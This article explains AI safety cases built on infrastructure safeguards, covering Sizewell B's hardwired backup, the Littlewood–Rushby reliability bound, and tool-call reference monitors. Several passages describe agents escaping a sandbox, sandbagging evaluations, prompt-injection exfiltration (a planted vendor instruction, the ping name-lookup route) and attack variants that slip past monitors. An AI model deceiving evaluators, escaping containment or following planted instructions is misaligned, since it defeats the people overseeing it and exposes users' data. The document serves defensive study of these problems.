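# AI Safety Cases Built on Infrastructure Rather Than Model Behaviour

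## Safety cases and the claims in them that do not depend on the model

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have written them for decades. Since 2024, AI companies, academics and governments have been working out what a safety case would have to contain for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it for flaws, and a board or regulator decides whether the system may go into use.

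Some claims in a safety case are about what a model has learned to do, such as refusing dangerous requests or following its instructions. Others are about the machinery and rules around the model. A firewall that blocks all traffic to the internet does so whichever model is running behind it, and a network engineer can confirm this without knowing anything about AI. These claims are attractive because models change every few months, while firewalls don't have to. But a barrier can be in place and still fail, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

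### Parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set out what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In the paper's example, a model open to the public fails if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. The argument consists of a top claim, sub-claims that together imply it, and an explanation of why they do. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims and includes test results, configuration records and reports from red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses). The scope covers the system's specification and the assumptions under which the argument holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until someone has made a convincing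 case that it is safe.

A small example shows how the parts fit. Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, access to customer records so that it can write reports. The top claim is "this agent cannot send company data outside". The company might support it with four sub-claims:

- The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code and agents inside it from reaching other systems, and the sandbox has one network route, which leads to a company gateway.
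- The gateway passes requests to two internal servers and drops everything else.
- Nothing the agent is able to do gets data past the sandbox and the gateway.
- The agent does not slip customer records into reports that staff forward to clients.

The argument is that data can leave only over the network or through staff, and that the sub-claims rule out both routes. The evidence would include the gateway's rule file, a log of failed attempts to reach outside addresses from within the sandbox, a red-team report, and test runs in which the agent handled planted records. Two of the assumptions are that administrators do not change the gateway's rules without review and that nobody gives the agent a second connection.

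Suppose that one of the two internal servers fetches web pages on request. The rule file and the connection log are still accurate, but the server provides a route to the internet because the argument relied on an assumption that nobody had written down. Buhl and colleagues say a main benefit of safety cases is that setting out the argument in full gives developers and reviewers a better chance of spotting such gaps.

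### From nuclear plants to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following rules about product design. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question that approach, because the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Safety cases required developers to argue that their systems were safe but let them choose their methods. The practice spread to defence, aerospace and, later, autonomous vehicles. Many authors draw their cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, a flow-chart format that links each goal to the strategy and evidence supporting it.

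Most AI writers take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted that wording in 2024 when it began a research programme on safety cases for AI. It noted that two developers already had the idea in their policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for its more dangerous future models, and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" as one level of mitigation. AISI also wrote that nobody could yet produce a full case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, since every known method of containing or aligning them depended on open research questions, and it proposed to start with detailed sketches.

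OpenAI took up safety cases later. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and described true safety cases as "an aspirational north star". By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

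Researchers disagree about how much the borrowed method is worth. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do. They also acknowledge that critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the assurance field, think well of safety cases but argue that the AI versions have drifted away from the practice that gave the method its reputation.

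Their main complaint is that most AI work treats a safety case as a justification written after training, when a company wants to release a model. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system is decommissioned. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the argument. They also find cases where evidence is attached directly to a claim with no argument connecting the two, such as the claim in one published template that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They warn of "paper safety", the industry's term for a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision. If AI developers adopt the name without the techniques, the record of safety cases in other industries is no longer a reason to use them for AI.

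The complaint about timing seems largely fair for work from 2024, some of which explicitly covered only deployment decisions. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 answer part of it because they apply during training, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that they leave out both internal and external deployment. Feakins and colleagues also suggest that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation around it, which bears directly on safeguards outside the model. Some AI researchers had implied that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for systems of low capability.

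### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) introduced the first widely used scheme for AI safety cases. It sorts the possible arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, and explains them with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control), or is free and able to steal it but strongly committed to the law (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the owner may have hired a security service and accept its manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference).

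In an inability argument, a red team lists ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe and designs safer "proxy tasks" to stand in for them. The developer then trains the system to do those tasks and shows that it still fails. A control argument has the same structure, but the system attempts the tasks under the developer's restrictions, and the red team assumes that some models and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm. A trustworthiness argument relies on evaluations of the system's behaviour across many circumstances. A deference argument relies on AI advisers whose judgement of other AI systems is at least as credible as human decision-makers' judgement.

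Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types of argument in that order as models improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities strong on practicality and on the weight of the evidence, but weak on scalability, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. The shift is well under way. In 2024, AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When developers can no longer argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, their safety cases have to rely more on control.

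This scheme relies on safeguards outside the model in two places. First, before anyone analyses what the AI might do, the developer has to justify assumptions about the deployment setting, for example that the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are secure. Second, control arguments depend on that assumption, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model with every restriction removed.

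Control is a broader category than infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues count filters on inputs and outputs as control measures, and one of their examples is a "watchdog" model that monitors an agent. The developer may distrust the agent completely but has to assume that the watchdog is reliable, and only a trustworthiness argument about the watchdog supports that assumption. A control argument can therefore contain a claim about the learned behaviour of the monitoring model.

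### Infrastructure safeguards and learned safeguards

An infrastructure safeguard works without machine learning. A learned safeguard is itself a trained model or a trained disposition, such as refusal training or a classifier that detects misuse. The infrastructure kind comes in six main forms:

- Access controls limit which people, accounts and programs can reach a model, a tool or a file.
- Weight security keeps outsiders and unauthorised staff from copying a model's weights.
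- Sandboxing confines an agent, and any code it runs, to an environment with few or no ways out.
- Rate limits cap the number of requests, actions or bytes that can pass in a given time.
- Human approval holds an action back until a person with the right authority signs off on it.
- Deployment scope fixes who may use a model, for what, with which tools and in which environment.

Deployment scope is only a statement of intent unless something enforces it, usually access controls. A requirement for human approval does not depend on the model because it does not come from training, although the person who approves can be careless or misled.

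A safeguard outside the main model can still be a learned system. Many developers place a classifier in front of their API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. Engineers can install, update or switch off this separate program without changing the main model, but its behaviour is still learned. Its makers can only estimate its error rates by testing, and somebody may find an input that fools it.

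OpenAI's August 2026 measures, as Help Net Security described them, include both infrastructure and controls that depend on the model. The infrastructure measures are stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and fewer standing privileges (access rights that stay on when nobody needs them). The company also runs activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. These classifiers are learned, and they probably depend on the monitored model more closely than a text filter does, because a newly trained model may represent the same idea in a different internal pattern.

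OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is a false positive. The deadline and the duty to pause are fixed rules that an auditor could check from records. But they apply only after a trained detector raises an alert, so they do not cover attacks that the detector misses. A safety case should make separate claims about the procedure and the detector, because each needs a different kind of evidence.

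### Configuration, sufficiency and behaviour claims

Besides separating infrastructure from learned safeguards, we need to separate the types of claim made about them, for which the assurance literature has no standard names. A configuration claim is that a safeguard is in place and works as specified, which can be supported without evidence about the model. A sufficiency claim is that the safeguard is enough to counter what a given model or attacker can do. A behaviour claim is that the model will not do, or will not try to do, something harmful.

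The replacement test shows the difference by identifying which evidence the developer must gather again if it swaps the model and changes nothing else. The results for the company with the report-writing agent are as follows.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has one network route, and the gateway passes traffic to two internal servers only | Configuration | Rule file, log of failed outside connections | Stands |
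| Nothing the agent is able to do gets data past the sandbox and gateway | Sufficiency | Red-team report, tests of the model's hacking skill | Reopens if capability has grown |
| The agent does not slip customer records into reports | Behaviour | Test runs with planted records | Void; the company must test the new model |

A "void" behaviour claim may still be true, and the new model may be more careful with customer records than the old one. But the test runs were observations of the old model, so they support a claim about the new one only as far as somebody can show that the two are alike. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the two ends of the table. For systems that keep changing, it recommends deductive argument for the mechanisms that control updates and rollbacks, and inductive comparison for judging whether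 a new version is as safe as the last.

Even a decision to leave the sufficiency claim alone requires some evidence about the new model, because the company has to test the model to know whether capability has grown. A margin of safety can reduce the work. If the red team showed that the old agent was far from being able to defeat the sandbox, a modest improvement need not reopen the question. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer must prepare a new case once the model has used up that margin. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) also lists capability growth within the period a claim covers among the timing problems in its worked case for a coding agent.

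A model might deliberately perform below its ability in tests, which is known as sandbagging. If the company cannot rule that out, its estimate of what the new agent can do depends partly on an assumption about how the agent behaves in tests. The sufficiency claim then depends on a behaviour claim, even though the safeguard is just a network gateway.

The test also has limits for configuration claims, because all else rarely stays the same when the model changes. A new model often comes with new tools and supporting software, any of which can open a network route that the old setup lacked, so the company should then check its configuration again. Configuration claims can also stop being true without a change of model, for instance when an administrator adds a third server to the gateway's list.

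### Why developers want such claims, and what can go wrong

Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why learned behaviour is hard to verify, even in a model with no hidden aims. First, conditions in use differ from those in testing. For example, users collectively may put far more effort into finding ways round a model's training than the evaluators did. Second, some inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur once the model is widely used.

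A safety case is harder to make for a more capable model, which might be able to sabotage its own evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sketched three possible safety cases for a future model of this kind and judged that none fully dealt with the risk. It called the difficulty recursive because the tests a developer would ordinarily use to measure a model's abilities and inclinations would themselves be open to sabotage. Firewall tests don't have this problem because a firewall can't sabotage them. The nuclear industry dealt with a related difficulty at Sizewell B, a British reactor with a hardwired backup beside its computer-based protection system.

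Behaviour also changes with training, so evidence about it goes out of date fastest while a model is still being made. OpenAI gives this as a reason for relying more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend). Alignment becomes more important once the model has wider access to the world.

Companies that buy access to a model have a simpler reason to rely on claims that do not depend on it. Barrett and colleagues examined a fictional robotics firm that wants a frontier coding agent to write product code. The firm would benefit from including a safety case for the model in its own larger case, but they found that frontier developers do not make these available. The firm can at least inspect its own network, permissions and review rules.

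A company can also fully verify a safeguard that is inadequate. In the running example, the gateway may drop every forbidden request in testing, yet run on software with a flaw that lets a sufficiently skilled agent take it over and send the data out. Buhl and colleagues argue that the top claim of any safety case must concern an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and not merely that its design meets a standard or that the developer followed good testing practice. Configuration claims, however well supported, cannot establish that outcome without a further claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

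That connecting claim is harder to support for AI than for most industrial hazards, because a model may search for weaknesses in the barrier that contains it, whereas a valve fails at a rate engineers can estimate. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security have historically been separate fields with separate kinds of case, and that moving from one to the other has proved difficult. Claims about sandboxes and stolen weights are largely security claims, which hold against particular adversaries and may stop holding as those adversaries improve.

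OpenAI drew this conclusion from the July incident, writing that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models." It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environment. This directly tests whether the containment is sufficient, but the result holds only for models about as capable as the ones that made the attempt. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to require all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. Their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

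## The hardwired backup at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor

Nuclear engineers faced an early version of the sufficiency problem when they began to let computers shut reactors down. Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast of England, has two protection systems. Either can "trip" the reactor, which means stopping the chain reaction and putting the plant in a safe state. The primary system runs on software. The secondary system does a smaller job and is hardwired, with fixed circuits and no program. This pairing let the operator use software whose reliability it could demonstrate only to a limited degree. It later prompted a mathematical result about how much protection a simple backup adds.

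### Why the reactor has two protection systems

A protection system compares signals such as coolant temperature with set thresholds. When enough of its channels show an out-of-range value, it drops the control rods and operates the necessary pumps and valves. The primary system at Sizewell B needed about 100,000 lines of code for this, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group set up by a British advisory committee on nuclear safety.

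Both systems were being designed by June 1989. A minister told Parliament that the computer-based system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system used established British technology, as another minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). Even with this backup, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). That took about 250 person-years of work, according to *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* by Welbourne, who had worked for a firm that helped to review the software.

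Welbourne also gives the arithmetic for using two systems. Many national regulators want the combined frequency of all radioactive releases to stay below about one in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can occur up to ten times a year. If protection fails one time in ten million, such a fault leads to 10 × 10⁻⁷ releases a year, or one in a million years. But nobody could justify a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a single system, however many duplicate parts it had, because one human error in design, manufacture or operation can disable all the duplicates at once. For a fault expected once in a thousand years, a system that fails one time in a thousand already meets the target, which fits the decision to have the secondary system protect against only the more frequent faults.

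A system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when it ought to act. Littlewood and colleagues give the requirements at Sizewell B as 10⁻³ for the software-based primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the simpler hardwired secondary, which therefore had the stricter target. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that separate assessments found both systems met their targets. The reliability claims were limited by the rate assigned to common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several redundant parts, rather than by the rate at which components fail at random.

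### What testing could show about the software

A system that fails on a fraction p of demands will pass n randomly chosen tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below 10⁻³, testers need to run enough tests that a system with p = 10⁻³ would have only a 1% chance of passing them all. That takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁴ with the same confidence takes about 46,000. Each test at Sizewell B took about five minutes, so one test rig would need about 16 days for the first claim and 160 days for the second. A claim of 10⁻⁷ would take more than 400 years.

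Littlewood and colleagues concluded that testers might demonstrate 10⁻⁴ at considerable expense, but that levels orders of magnitude stricter were "completely infeasible". Testing could therefore support the modest figure required of the software, but could not have shown that the software was reliable enough to protect the reactor alone against frequent faults. Even demonstrating the modest figure requires a simulator that reproduces the mix of demands the reactor will generate, and someone to judge every result correctly.

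Engineers also cannot infer how a program will behave between tested inputs, as they often can with a physical structure. A bridge that survives a load of ten tonnes will usually survive nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next. Even small changes can cause serious failures, and the study group cites an alteration to American telephone switches that seemed too minor to test but brought down long-distance service on the Eastern seaboard for several hours. It advised that in many cases the only safe course is to treat a changed program as a new one and restart the evaluation. The replacement test follows the same reasoning. If Nuclear Electric had rewritten the primary software, it would have had to re-examine much of the evidence for the 10⁻³ figure, but the evidence about the hardwired circuits would have remained valid as long as the rewrite did not affect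 them.

### Why the two figures cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ gives the 10⁻⁷ in Welbourne's reasoning. The multiplication is valid only if one system is no more likely to fail when the other has failed. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) recounts how experiments with programs that separate teams wrote for the same task have repeatedly contradicted this assumption. Some demands are harder than others, so when one system fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and the other system is more likely to fail too.

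Multiplying two systems' failure probabilities can greatly understate the chance that both fail. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each system then has a failure probability of 10⁻³, and multiplication gives 10⁻⁶ for the pair. But if the two fail independently on any given hard demand, both will fail on 1% of the hard demands, which is 10⁻⁴ of all demands and a hundred times higher than the product. In general, the true probability is the product plus the covariance of the two systems' difficulty, a measure of how far the same demands are hard for both. An assessor who knows both failure probabilities still needs this covariance to calculate the probability for the pair, and it is very hard to measure.

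Industry practice was more permissive. Welbourne wrote that engineers could multiply the systems' failure probabilities if the systems were sufficiently diverse. He understood that Canada's Darlington plant claimed independence for two computer-based systems, at about 10⁻⁴ each. Littlewood and colleagues called claims of extremely high reliability on this basis "not believable" where both systems are software. The argument for independence is stronger for a hardwired backup, since it shares no code with the primary system. But in a footnote, Littlewood and colleagues wondered how well justified such claims were even for systems without software. Diversity helps on average, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much it helps in a particular plant.

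### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to do without the missing covariance when one system in a pair is very simple. The problem grew out of Bev Littlewood's work on the assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s, but the result came too late for the reactor's own safety case.

They call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. A will contain faults, so the most anyone can claim is that it fails rarely. B may be simple enough to have no faults at all. They call B "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs, and they ask how probable it is that B is not perfect. Their result is:

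P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on that demand) × P(B is not perfect)

The pair fails only if A fails and B is flawed, because a perfect B would have acted. Nobody knows how often a flawed B would fail together with A, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which it fails every time A does. The probability that the pair fails is then the probability that A fails and B is flawed. Whether B is flawed is the same on every demand, so A's failure on one demand doesn't change the probability that B is flawed, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. Hard demands don't affect the result, because the most they could do is make a flawed B fail whenever A does, which the proof already assumes.

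Suppose A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw. The bound is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The Sizewell B figures are different, although their product is the same. The 10⁻⁴ for the reactor's hardwired system was its probability of failing on demand, but the bound would need the probability that the system had any design fault.

The result depends on several assumptions:

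- Demands arrive at random, in the proportions that occur in real operation.
- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself, and very little machinery connects the two.
- Engineers have identified the right critical failures. A proof that B meets its specification is not enough if the specification is wrong.
- The two probabilities are known. In practice assessors estimate them, and doubt about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing, for instance, they may begin to wonder whether anyone understood the requirements that both channels were built to meet.

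Littlewood and Rushby add a term C to the product to account for doubts and causes of failure common to both channels, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. British nuclear guidance recommended the same figure as a limit on claims about common causes. Littlewood and Rushby's example uses 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With the smaller numbers above, the total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from whatever the two channels share, and improving either channel further would barely reduce it.

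The probability that B is flawed is also hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed software, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such a quantity. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* deals with the assessors' uncertainty. It shows that they can multiply the figures for A and B if they add together their doubts about each, so someone 95% sure of the figure for A and 90% sure of the figure for B can be at least 85% sure of the product. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

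### When an agent chooses the demands

A stuck valve or a failed pump is unrelated to the backup's weak points, so it is reasonable to treat the demands a reactor places on its backup as random. But an AI agent trying to get past a barrier can choose its actions. Littlewood and Rushby did not derive the following arithmetic, which extends their model to that case.

The bound for the same two channels is much weaker if an agent searches for an input that defeats both. The figure of 10⁻⁴ for channel A meant that inputs which defeat it are rare in ordinary use. Such inputs still exist, and the software fails on them every time until someone fixes the fault, so an agent that finds one can use it at will. In the worst case, A therefore fails with probability 1. The pair still holds if B is perfect, but if B has a flaw, the worst case assumes that the agent finds it and can exploit it together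 with the flaw in A. The bound now depends only on the probability that B has a flaw, and becomes 1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times weaker than before.

The new figure of 10⁻³ is the probability, when an agent is searching for flaws, that the backup was flawed from the start, whereas 10⁻⁷ is the risk of failure on each random demand. If a thousand companies each relied on a separately built guard of this quality, we would expect one of the guards to have a flaw, and a capable agent behind it could escape repeatedly. Months without an escape would be weak evidence that the other 999 guards were sound, since the agents might not have found a flaw yet.

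Real agents will often do worse than this, because they may have few attempts or no way to study the guard beforehand. A developer could use those limits to argue for a figure below 10⁻³, but the argument would depend on the agent's skill and would need checking again for each new model. The bound of 10⁻³ does not depend on the agent's skill, so a sufficiency claim based on it could remain valid when the model changes, which is rare in AI safety.

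Two things could still undermine the claim. First, "perfect" means perfect only for the inputs the engineers considered. Littlewood and colleagues observe that many software failures occur in states the designers had ruled out as impossible, as when the Ariane 5 rocket failed while running code written for the flight conditions of Ariane 4. An agent may produce inputs that no reactor would, so an estimate of 10⁻³ based on natural faults would not apply to agents. Second, the suggested value of 10⁻⁵ for the common-cause term C describes shared weaknesses that a plant might run into by accident, whereas an agent can look for them. The internal server that fetched web pages for the report-writing agent was one such shared weakness.

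### Simple guards around AI components

Robin Bloomfield, a member of the 1998 study group, and John Rushby, co-author of the bound, applied this engineering tradition to AI in "Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective" (2024). They propose to place little trust in the AI element and much more in simple guards around it, which engineers can assure by conventional methods. The study group had recommended against using neural networks in high-integrity systems at all, because their behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. With such a guard, a developer can use a component that nobody knows how to validate, as long as the guard covers every way the component could do serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby's other papers on the subject include "AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach".

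Aircraft designers already use something similar. In what Littlewood and Rushby call a monitored architecture, one complex channel performs all the system's functions while a simple monitor checks that it stays within safe limits. If the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the complex channel's output. Engineers can make the monitor small enough to prove correct mathematically, or generate it automatically from a formal statement of the safety rule. A reference monitor, a small fixed program that checks each action an AI agent proposes, has the same basic design.

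A monitor is useful only if its alarm gets through. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and both had known faults. The one in charge was calculating the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device also measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew when they fell too low. It worked, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had been detected as failed. An AI guard would have the same weakness if it relied on the agent's own account of its actions, or on a log that the agent could edit.

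Littlewood and Rushby use the incident to argue that a monitor should check the safety properties of the whole system, such as whether each engine's tank has enough fuel, rather than whether each component meets its own specification. An equivalent monitor for the report-writing agent would check whether customer data is leaving the network, wherever it comes from, rather than whether the agent is using its tools as documented.

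British regulators have continued to ask for evidence that backups are independent. The designers of the EPR, a later reactor type, added a non-computerised safety system to the British version. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's list of issues to resolve before safety-related construction included demonstrating that this system was diverse from the computer-based ones. AI developers could adopt this requirement almost unchanged, along with the preference for simplicity. They could also keep the same guard through several model replacements, provided its rules still cover everything each new model can reach.

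The approach becomes much harder to apply when the guard has to interpret its inputs. A reactor trip depends on physical quantities that instruments measure directly. Even there, the processing of sensor data can be a weak point. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering false readings. A guard that must recognise a deceptive email or dangerous biological advice will probably need a trained model, and nobody could plausibly claim that such a guard is perfect. The bound is useful for AI mainly where engineers can define the forbidden act without interpretation, for example as a connection to an unlisted address or a transfer with no signature.

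A general-purpose agent also has no single safe state. Shutting down a reactor costs money and the fuel still needs cooling, but engineers know what a safely tripped reactor looks like and can design for it. If a guard stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, patients may be worse off than if the agent had finished. Littlewood and Rushby make a similar point about aircraft monitors, where losing a function can itself be dangerous and some larger system has to take over. A guard that stops things too readily also does harm, and adding a second channel that can trip a system increases unnecessary trips. It is more practical to define a safe response for each type of action than for the agent as a whole. Refusing the report-writing agent a network connection, for instance, does little more than delay the report.

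## Fixed permission checks on an agent's tool calls

The easiest place to put a simple guard on an AI agent is where it calls its tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "write a file". The model only writes out the call, and ordinary software carries it out. A reference monitor between the two allows or blocks each call according to written rules.

Security engineers have used fixed permission checks since the 1970s. Since 2025, several research groups have applied them to AI agents, mainly to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read.

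### How a monitor stops a malicious document

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an email agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary back. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted instruction as if the user had written it. In this case, it opens a confidential file and proposes an email forwarding its contents to the attacker.

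The proposed call doesn't look wrong on its own, since sending email is part of the agent's job. The monitor has to know where the contents came from. Taint tracking supplies this by labelling data at its source and passing the labels on to everything that depends on it. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, handles the attack as follows:

1. The file system returns the vendor document, and FORGE records it as untrusted input.
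2. The file system returns the confidential file, and FORGE records it as sensitive.
3. The model proposes the email. FORGE suspends the call and traces back every event that could have influenced it, so the email inherits both labels.
4. The monitor applies the policy, which denies any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.
5. FORGE blocks the email and returns the reason to the agent, which can go back to the summary.

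It is hard to tell which parts of its input a model used to produce a given output, so FORGE's tracing is deliberately cautious and treats each output as depending on the entire input.

Palumbo and colleagues ran a similar attack on an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials is a small number, but trials aren't the main argument for the monitor.

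### Why the guarantee does not mention the model

If every action that matters passes through the monitor, which security engineers call complete mediation, and the monitor applies its policy correctly, then no action that the policy forbids will run. This holds even if the model is gullible, poisoned by an attacker, or pursuing aims of its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends designing agents so that the security argument holds across models. In a safety case, this would be a configuration claim, and it would still hold after a change of model.

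The argument has three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The policy is correct.** If the policy permits an unsafe action, the monitor will let it through.
- **The trusted computing base is sound.** This is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the monitor, the policy, the operating system, the sandbox and the code that attaches and passes on the labels. The model can attack any part of it that it can reach.
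- **No channel avoids the monitor.** FORGE intercepts calls made through common agent frameworks and web libraries. A program that opened a raw network connection would bypass it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a policy error of this kind. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. The permission check worked as configured, but the list it used wrongly allowed "ping" to run without approval. Ping checks whether another computer is reachable, and it first looks up that computer's name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could hide an instruction in a code file, have the agent read secret keys, and collect the keys from the name lookup.

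The wording of a policy also determines whether it covers a model that misbehaves on its own. The rule in the email example blocks a message only if untrusted input influenced it, so it would not apply if the agent read only the confidential file and decided by itself to send it out. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an older military-style policy, under which an agent cleared for secret material can write only to recipients with at least the same clearance. That policy blocks the email whether or not untrusted input influenced it. Rules written against prompt injection therefore need to be checked before anyone cites them as protection against a misaligned model.

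### A comparison of prompts, monitors and human approval

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compares three kinds of defence. The first kind works through the model and includes a warning in the prompt, "spotlighting" (marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it), and a second model call that tries to detect attacks. The second kind consists of reference monitors of increasing strictness. The third is human approval, with taint tracking used to decide when to ask for it.

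The test environment had 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some that change the settings of industrial equipment. The attackers ranged from a naive one to a fully compromised model that tried every attack in the library. An adaptive attacker between these extremes had up to 25 attempts, varied the details of its calls and remembered which variants the monitor had blocked. A separate program checked whether any unauthorised action had taken place and scored the harm from 0 to 10 according to the tool used.

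In simulation, the adaptive attacker eventually defeated every defence that worked through the model. The effectiveness of monitors depended heavily on how carefully they were written. The 33 working attack variants included adding a second recipient to an email and using a web address that resembles a permitted one. A plain list of permitted tools would admit 27 of the variants, naive checks on the arguments of each call would admit 18, and hardened checks 6. The strictest monitor, which allowed only the calls that the particular task needed and restricted where confidential data could go, would admit one.

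The simulation also varied how readily the model followed planted instructions. As the model went from very resistant to very compliant, the share of attacks that got past the prompt warning rose from 2% to 98%. With the strictest monitor, the share rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. With a fully compromised model, attacks succeeded in 23% of episodes, and none involved a severe action. Aljumaily and colleagues describe this as enforcement that does not vary with the model's susceptibility.

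They then ran two real open-weight models, with 156 attack episodes for each defence and model. The table gives the share of episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call, followed by the share in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 66% | 86% / 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 65% | 55% / 55% |
| Warning, spotlighting and detector | 12% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
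| List of permitted tools | 63% / 42% | 88% / 67% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% / 9% | 81% / 22% |
| Strictest monitor | 64% / 1% | 84% / 8% |

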